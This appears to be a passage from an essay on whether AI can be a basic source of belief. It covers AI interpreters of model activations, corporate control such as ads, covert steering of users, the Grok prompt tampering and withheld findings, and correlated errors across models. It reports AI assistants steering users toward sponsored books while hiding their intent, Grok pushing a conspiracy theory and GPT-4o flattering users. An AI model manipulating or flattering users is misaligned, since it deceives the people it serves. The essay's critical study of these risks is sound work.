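Models contain far more internal activity than people can read, so researchers increasingly use AI to interpret it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. One AI system turns this list into a written description, and another tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model being interpreted, with some changes to their structure. The developers first train them on summaries of text, then reward them for recovering the numbers accurately.

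The systems in the paper recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the numbers. But the reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so in principle the two systems could do well with a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the preliminary training and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language were enough to keep the descriptions readable.

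The descriptions sometimes include invented details. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Researchers can catch this mistake by reading the text, but they can't check the same way whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe its beliefs directly. Instead, they made the tests more realistic and found that the descriptions mentioned such suspicions less often.

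People can also use a description as a lead and investigate it by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English speaker in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. In another experiment, they edited a description of a planned rhyme, replacing a rabbit with a mouse, and used the result to alter the model's internal state. The poem changed to match the edit about half the time.

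So using AI to interpret AI isn't automatically circular. People can dig where a metal detector beeps without already trusting it, and what they find is evidence about the detector too. But the circularity returns when nobody can check the interpretation independently. Suppose the interpreter reports that the historians' AI weighed the excavation records carefully before it answered. If no experiment or document can test that report, the historians have only replaced an uncheckable answer about the city with another about the AI.

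Even if the interpreter had a good record on reports that people can test, the historians would need a reason to trust its other reports, as they did with the original AI. The interpreter also began as a copy of the model it describes, so it may have inherited some of the same flaws. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reid's argument now counts against the AI because the model and its interpreter have the same origin. Anyone who has a reason to doubt the model needs a separate reason to trust the interpreter.

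## Corporate control

Most leading AI systems belong to a company, whereas nobody owns human eyesight. The owner can change the system, withhold it or its findings, decide how it will answer a question, and profit from what users believe. Reid's sceptic had to consider that a maker might have given us faulty faculties, but people who rely on an AI also have to consider that its maker can keep changing it while they use it.

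Ownership can undermine trust in three ways. The owner may have a motive to mislead users. A reliable system may be easy to make unreliable, even against the owner's wishes. And users may be unable to notice when the system changes. These problems can occur separately. A mining company that owns a newspaper has a motive to mislead readers about mining, though they may notice immediately. A kitchen scale is easy to knock out of adjustment, though nobody wants it to be wrong.

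### A motive to mislead

Suppose the company that owns the historians' AI also sells disease-resistant seed and wants people to think that crop disease destroys cities. Using the earlier example's figures, the AI's answer would raise the historians' estimate for crop disease from 20 percent to about 43 percent. A one-in-four chance that the company fixed the answer in advance would be a defeater that weakens this support, so the answer should then raise their estimate only to about 30 percent.

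Real companies are more likely to care what people buy than why an ancient city emptied. SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm, ran 50,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode both showed adverts for roughly 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). According to company policies collected in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI labels adverts, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of adverts.

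If OpenAI keeps to its policy, an advert beside an answer gives no more reason to doubt the answer than a newspaper advert gives to doubt the news. But an advert can affect a model's answers even when it is labelled. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advert raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 percent.

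Models will also favour a sponsor when told to. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book, using either a search engine or an AI shopping assistant. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". When the search engine put these books near the top of its results, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When the researchers told the assistant to steer people towards them, 61.2 percent did. The results did not differ significantly between the five leading models tested.

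Users can sometimes protect themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that most of 23 models would recommend a more expensive sponsored flight when nudged. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated their experiments on twelve models, and a short extra request from the user removed the effect in all of them. According to the paper, though, educating users probably won't help against harmful sponsored products. A traveller who asks for a table can compare the prices, but the historians have nothing to compare "crop disease" with.

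There is less evidence about politics than about shopping. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* suggests that a model's political answers could favour a party that has paid the company, or the company's owners' views. How much this should worry users depends on the subject. The untestable forecast about the fertiliser, for example, would matter a great deal to the fertiliser's makers and their competitors.

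### The change to Grok's instructions

A system can become unreliable even when its owner has good intentions. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. A prompt here means the standing instructions that a model receives with each user's question. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and values.

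xAI also admitted that the person had got round its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised further checks. It had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an unauthorised change too, as The Decoder (2025) reports.

This case shows that someone can change a system's answers by editing a paragraph of its instructions, without retraining the model. If xAI's account is right, it isn't evidence that the owner wanted to mislead anyone. Still, users could not have predicted Grok's answers on South Africa on the morning of 14 May from a track record compiled up to 13 May. Such a system may be reliable without being safe in the epistemologist's sense, because its answers could easily have been wrong. A person's eyesight can't be redirected in this way, although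 illness or drugs can damage it.

### Changes that users don't notice

People noticed the change to Grok because it was clumsy. A model that discussed South Africa only when users asked about it might have misled them for much longer.

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, few people detected a subtler influence. Only 22 percent reported any bias when the assistant was steering them, and this fell to 15 percent when the researchers also told it to hide its intentions. Hiding its intentions made the assistant less persuasive, but 40.7 percent of people still chose a sponsored book. Those who noticed the steering could often identify the promoted books, so the main difficulty was noticing it.

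In another version, the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, but 55.5 percent still chose one. The difference from 61.2 percent could be due to chance. But choosing a book is partly a matter of taste, so these results don't show that people would accept a false statement as readily.

To watch for changes, the historians could ask their AI the same 200 checkable questions every week. This would reveal a general decline in accuracy, but not a change that affected only answers about cities nobody can excavate. If the AI changed its explanation for the abandoned city, they would at least know that something had happened. But if the company had set the answer before they first asked, they would see no change.

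### Findings kept back

An owner can also affect what people believe by withholding true answers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

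There is a good case for withholding the methods for now. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no quick repair to a program will remove them, and organisations need time to move to newer standards that the findings don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Until others have moved, publishing the methods could help attackers more than defenders.

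Secrecy also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the statement appeared. Outsiders have to take the companies' word that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They also learn less from a company's silence. If a company published every weakness its models found, its silence about a particular cipher would be some evidence that the cipher was sound. That evidence is much weaker once people know that the company withholds some findings.

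People with access to these secret findings can still check them. A cryptographer, for example, could test an attack without trusting the AI that discovered it. Withholding the findings can therefore leave most people with no evidence of their own without making the AI a basic source of belief.

### Whether anyone can answer for an AI

In ordinary science, people rely on findings they can't check because they trust the colleagues who produced them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI breaks this arrangement. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which holds that members of a research team have to trust one another because modern research involves so many specialists that nobody can vouch for all of the team's results. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, since a colleague who invents data betrays the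 team, while a rope that snaps only disappoints the climber who relied on it. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can be trustworthy in this sense.

Scientists have grounds for trusting one another. They document their work so that others can check it, and peer review and training help catch errors, though reviewers have to be trustworthy too. Relying on instruments also depends on trusting people. When we cross a bridge, Koskinen writes, we trust its engineers and builders rather than the bridge. Likewise, a biologist may use a microscope she doesn't understand because someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it.

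Many AI systems are essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense that no human could know everything relevant about how they reach their results. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for these systems, including for choices that depend on values, such as how to weigh a false alarm against a missed case. Testing can show that a system is reliable, but in her view that justifies relying on the system without justifying trust in it.

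She gives an example of how such systems can fail. Researchers designed a printed patch of swirling colours that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A scientist whose classifier labels a seagull a toaster will probably notice, but may miss an equally serious mistake that looks plausible.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen is too strict in assuming that people can take full responsibility for a system only if they fully understand how it works. Peters suggests that they need only be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

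Peters argues that parents are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old, though the child's brain is more opaque than any AI. He adds that researchers don't fully understand their own minds, so Koskinen's condition would prevent them from taking responsibility for their own work. Koskinen points out that scientists have to justify their claims publicly, whatever went on in their heads. Peters answers that the reasons scientists give are often reconstructions too, and that the scientific community accepts them if they are plausible and fit the data. He also worries that her condition would excuse AI companies from responsibility for their products.

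Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask. But his own condition requires developers to make sure that the system is reliable, and they can't confirm this for outputs that can't be checked. The comparison with parents has a similar limit, because a window broken by a child is easy to notice, but nobody may ever find out that an AI was wrong about the city. Parents who pay for the window also give nobody a reason to believe what the child says, so being liable for a source's mistakes doesn't make someone able to vouch for its answers.

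Holding the company accountable can still help, though the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company would gain £1 million by slanting an answer and would face a £20 million fine if caught. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is £2 million, which is more than the gain. If the chance falls to 1 percent, the expected fine is only £200,000, and the company can expect to profit from cheating.

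Accountability can discourage a company from making its AI lie, even when nobody can check the AI's answers. An investigator who doesn't know why a city emptied could still catch the company by finding an instruction to answer "crop disease" or a payment from a seed merchant. Accountability does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a careful company with no motive to mislead could still own an AI that is usually wrong about such cities.

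### Other sources with interested owners

Someone might object that human testimony is just as controlled. Governments decide what schools teach, newspapers have owners, and companies pay for research on their own products. If control by an interested party ruled out default trust, people couldn't trust much of what they learned at school. Anti-reductionists about testimony can treat a speaker's interests as a possible reason for doubt without giving up default trust, and defenders of AI can treat its owners' interests the same way.

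This is a good argument against treating ownership as a special disqualification, but owners usually have less control over people than over an AI. A newspaper owner who wants to print a false story has to get it past reporters and editors, any of whom might refuse or tell a rival, while whoever changed Grok's instructions only had to get past a review process.

Control also lets people correct mistakes. xAI reversed the change to Grok, and OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it. Nobody can correct eyesight this way, and people keep seeing the same optical illusions even after learning about them. Whether control makes a source better or worse depends on who has that control and whether others can see how they use it.

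### Reducing the owner's power

BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that after the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone can now check them for suspicious instructions. Readers still have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use, and they can't use the prompts to detect a bias that came from training.

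Outside auditors could look further, but they would need a right to see these systems' objectives, constraints and logs. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is hard without them. Peters also suggests independent auditing bodies. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that trustworthy AI systems should demonstrate competence, falsifiability and intellectually virtuous behaviour, with technical records of where information came from. An answer that can't be checked isn't falsifiable in any ordinary sense, but auditors could still use such records to trace what went into it.

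Open-weight models reduce the company's power most directly. The company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that produce its answers, and users can run their own copy. The company can't alter that copy, add adverts to it or take it away. Historians could keep one version for decades, so a track record they compiled this year would still apply to it.

Users give up some capability in return. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open model by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have stronger private models, so the real gap could be larger. The gap also varies by subject, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry)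 finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. For most historians, a model that nobody else can change would be worth a three-month delay.

A model's weights don't show what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. If the developer trained a bias into the model, every copy has it. Open release also removes the benefits of control. If OpenAI had released the weights of the update that made its model flatter users, it could not have recalled them from people who had downloaded them. Nor can a company restrict access to a dangerous ability once the weights are public.

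### Bar or defeater

Corporate ownership matters to whether an AI is basic in the default sense, because an owner who has a motive to mislead and can do so unnoticed is a reason to doubt the AI. Ownership doesn't stop an AI from being basic in the circularity sense, which depends only on what arguments there are for its reliability.

People can remove this defeater, at least in principle. Someone who fears that a pill has made them hallucinate can trust their eyes again once they learn the pill was harmless, without proving that vision is reliable. Similarly, if the historians saw a 25 percent chance that the seed company had fixed the AI's answer, and an audit reduced that chance to 1 percent, their estimate for crop disease should rise from about 30 percent to about 42 percent, close to what it was before they suspected anything.

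But fears about pills are rare, whereas anyone who knows that an AI has a powerful owner with its own interests has some reason for doubt from the start. An audit also goes out of date when the company changes the system, unless users keep a fixed copy. Unlike trust in perception, trust in a company's AI would therefore need continuing evidence about the company's conduct. Even after a perfect audit, the historians could only return to their original estimate of 43 percent, which rested on a guess about how often the AI is right.

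## Shared errors across AI models and versions

The historians could also ask other companies' models why the city emptied. If three models all give "crop disease" as the cause, one company's bias is less likely to explain the answer. But agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the models' errors are independent, meaning that if one model is wrong, the others are no more likely to be wrong. Wittgenstein gave the example of a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that its reports are true.

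### Three models that agree

Suppose three models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 percent of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose a common flaw makes all three fail on 5 percent of questions. Each model is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, so it must also err on about 5.26 percent of the other questions (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.10). If those other errors are independent, the proportion of questions on which all three fail is

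0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501.

The models now fail together on about 5.01 percent of questions, about fifty times as often as before, even though each model's accuracy has not changed.

Agreement among AI models is much weaker evidence when they share a flaw. If three models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, an answer they all give is 99.9 percent likely to be right. If half of each model's errors instead come from a shared flaw that makes all three wrong on the same 5 percent of questions, the probability is only about 94 percent. Consulting more models wouldn't remove the flaw. Ten independent models would all be wrong about once in ten billion questions, while ten models with the flaw would still all be wrong 5 percent of the time.

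Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses the same formula and reports a similar figure for real models. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. The rate estimated from how often pairs of models failed together was only about 2 percent. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these shared failures, since a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong.

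Comparing models in pairs can miss a flaw they all share. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. All three get the first one wrong, and each gets a different one of the remaining three wrong. Each model is then wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as we would expect if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together on a quarter of the questions, twice the one-eighth we would expect from independent errors.

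### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

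Some wrong options look plausible to everybody, so agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that the models' errors have a common cause. But plausibility is a poor explanation for the most extreme cases. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

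Shared errors limit what people can gain by taking a majority vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions about Colombian law, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the panel is worth

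*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a model could be marked wrong for reading a sentence more carefully than most people did. But the panel of models was worth only about two independent votes on another test, which had definite right answers.

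These measurements all need an answer key, and nobody has one for the abandoned city. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) partly avoids this problem by extending consistency checks from one model to two. It uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and people can detect it without knowing which statement is true.

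In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten, they also accept the true statement, so people can detect the error from the contradiction. In the other four, they reject the true statement, and their answers look the same as if both models were right. If the historians' models share a mistake about the city and their answers are consistent with it, this method won't find it.

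### Whether better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models often agree because they are often right. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much models agreed beyond what their accuracy would predict, taking account of how confident the models were. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with models from other developers in its group, and found more similar errors in the more accurate groups.

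Both studies used models that are now old, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike when trading in financial markets. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had nearly unrelated errors across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models averaged 0.90. More capable models have often made more similar errors, but this exception suggests that they don't have to.

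Even where the trend holds, better models may fail together less often because they make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose three weak models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions and all wrong together on 4 percent, while three strong models are each wrong on 5 percent and all wrong together on 3 percent. The strong models share fewer errors, but when one of them is wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that the other two are also wrong, compared with 20 percent for the weak models. Other models are therefore less useful for catching the errors that remain.

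### How flaws pass from one version to the next

A new version of a model can correct its predecessor's mistakes, but it can also inherit them. The simplest cause is shared training data. For example, if new versions and rival companies' models learn from the same documents, they may all pick up the legend that an earthquake destroyed a city. *Three Ceilings* (2026) describes research by Kuai and colleagues that links similar behaviour across model families to shared training text, similar methods of shaping models' behaviour, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

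Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make models from different companies more alike. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 200 examples of Anthropic's Claude carrying out tasks. On a measure of similarity in tool use, its score with Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its score with a third company's model fell slightly. The experiment did not measure errors, but a model that copies another's habits may copy its errors too.

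OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit through several versions of its models. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. The company found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured creature metaphors. Only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses used that personality, but they contained two-thirds of all uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI found many examples of the habit in the data used to train GPT-5.5, and thinks that reusing models' outputs as training data can reinforce such habits.

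The company withdrew the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the mentions of goblins came back. People noticed them because goblins are out of place in an answer about software. A tendency to blame crop disease for the fall of ancient cities could pass from version to version in the same way without looking odd.

Developers often use one model to score another's answers, which can preserve mistakes more directly. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers that differed from its own wrong ones. If an old model that repeats the earthquake legend grades a new one that correctly rejects it, training on those grades will push the new model back towards the legend.

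A trait can even pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how it works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the numbers, so the data never mention cats, and train a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats.

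The effect can last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a model favor owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl-favoring model generated. They trained another copy on the second model's numbers, and so on for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its student did so in 55.6 percent of its answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. Without its standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of the preference. Testing only a model's answers can therefore miss traits it has inherited.

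In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, subliminal learning worked only if the teacher and student had the same starting model or starting models that behaved alike. It therefore better explains flaws that persist across one company's models than flaws that rival companies' models share, although Vo and colleagues mention later work in which ordinary prose carried a trait between models of different designs. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole student rather than a small add-on to it, and mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Evidence that a liking for owls can spread this way also doesn't show that a false belief about history can.

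### What sight and touch add

Checking one sense against another also requires the senses to be independent. A straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Touch can correct sight here because water bends light without changing how the stick feels.

Yet people also share many perceptual errors. Almost everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, so a thousand witnesses to its size would be little better than one. The senses can even combine to mislead people. When two boxes weigh the same, the smaller one usually feels heavier, even to people who lift them by strings and know their sizes only by sight.

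Shared error is therefore not enough to distinguish AI from perception. But people can discover these illusions by using perception in other ways. A pea held at arm's length covers the moon equally well in both positions, and the boxes balance on a pair of scales. If every AI model made the same mistake about the abandoned city, the historians would have no comparable way to discover it.

People's errors also seem to overlap less than those of AI models, at least in some kinds of judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about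 2.1.

### Whether AI has separate senses

Sight and touch are separate because they respond to different things through different organs. The nearest equivalent in AI might be models that come from different companies, have different designs, or learn from different evidence.

Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to judge whether statements were true, and found that the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But both models accepted the same false statement in 9.8 percent of cases within a family and 8.9 percent across families. With another way of reading the internal activity, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family. In Kohli's panel, each of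 the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies.

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to an alternative called Mamba may not make models' errors more diverse either. Gorbett and colleagues found that reading a model's internal activity instead of its answers made judgements more accurate but left their errors just as correlated, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

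Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by looking at how models write. They measured how much structure responses shared by compressing them in pairs, as a computer compresses files. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses shared less structure also gave fewer identical wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups, a useful improvement but far smaller than what touch adds to sight.

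Giving AI systems different evidence is the most promising way to reduce shared errors. One AI might learn only from excavation records and another only from pollen in lake mud. If both concluded that crops had failed, a mistake in the excavation records couldn't explain the agreement. AI systems that run experiments could also get results that no earlier text had influenced. These systems would come closest to having separate senses, because each would get different information directly from the world.

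If people could interpret the pollen or the experiment themselves, though, they could check the answer without relying on AI. Separate evidence would therefore best support treating a class of AI systems as a basic source of belief if only AI could interpret that evidence. The systems could then correct one another much as the senses do, while people still couldn't confirm from outside that the class as a whole was reliable.

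People would also need some reason to think that the systems' errors were independent. They can measure this only on questions whose answers they know, and the results may not carry over to other questions. In Chen's study, at least one model got each of 79 science questions right when they were multiple-choice. When the models had to answer in their own words, they all failed on the same ten. If a change of format can matter this much, tests on cities with known histories give little assurance about the city under the reservoir.

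### When AI families contradict each other

Suppose the historians consult two rival families of models, and one gives disease as the main cause of the city's abandonment while the other gives drought. If there was only one main cause, at least one family is wrong. If the families contradict each other on 40 of 100 such questions, they have made at least 40 errors between them, so their average error rate is at least 20 percent. The historians can work this out without knowing any of the correct answers.

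Families A and B could both be basic in the circularity sense, although they contradict each other about the city and can't both be right. When B contradicts A, it gives A no support, so an argument for A's reliability still has to use A's own answers, and the same is true of B. Grouping them together would form a wider class that was also basic but gave conflicting answers.

The default sense is different because it allows for defeaters. If AI deserved default trust at all, a historian who had heard only from A might be entitled to believe it. Once she learns that B disagrees, she has a reason for doubt, and she can't dismiss B if it deserves her trust equally. Without a reason to prefer one family, she should believe neither about the city. She could still favour disease if she knew that A was more accurate on such questions, but she has no way to find that out.

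People also disagree about what they see, as they did in 2015 over whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold. The disagreement gave both groups a reason to doubt what they saw in the photograph, but not to stop trusting their eyes in general. People could look at the dress itself in ordinary light and see that it was blue and black.

People can sometimes confirm that someone else perceives something they themselves can't. For example, a colour-blind woman might have a red card and a green card that look identical to her. She numbers them on the back, shuffles them out of sight and asks a friend which is which. If he were guessing, his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so a run like that would be good evidence that the cards differ in a way he can see and she can't.

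The historians could try something similar if A marked some excavation records as showing signs of disease and B did not. They could shuffle the records, remove the site names and see whether A picked out the same ones each time. If it did, that would show that A was responding to something real in the records, but not that it was a sign of disease.

Rival families may be more useful as critics. B might point out that A's explanation depends on a misdated grain sample, and the historians could check the date themselves. If B was right, they would have good reason to doubt A's explanation, but not yet a reason to believe in the drought.
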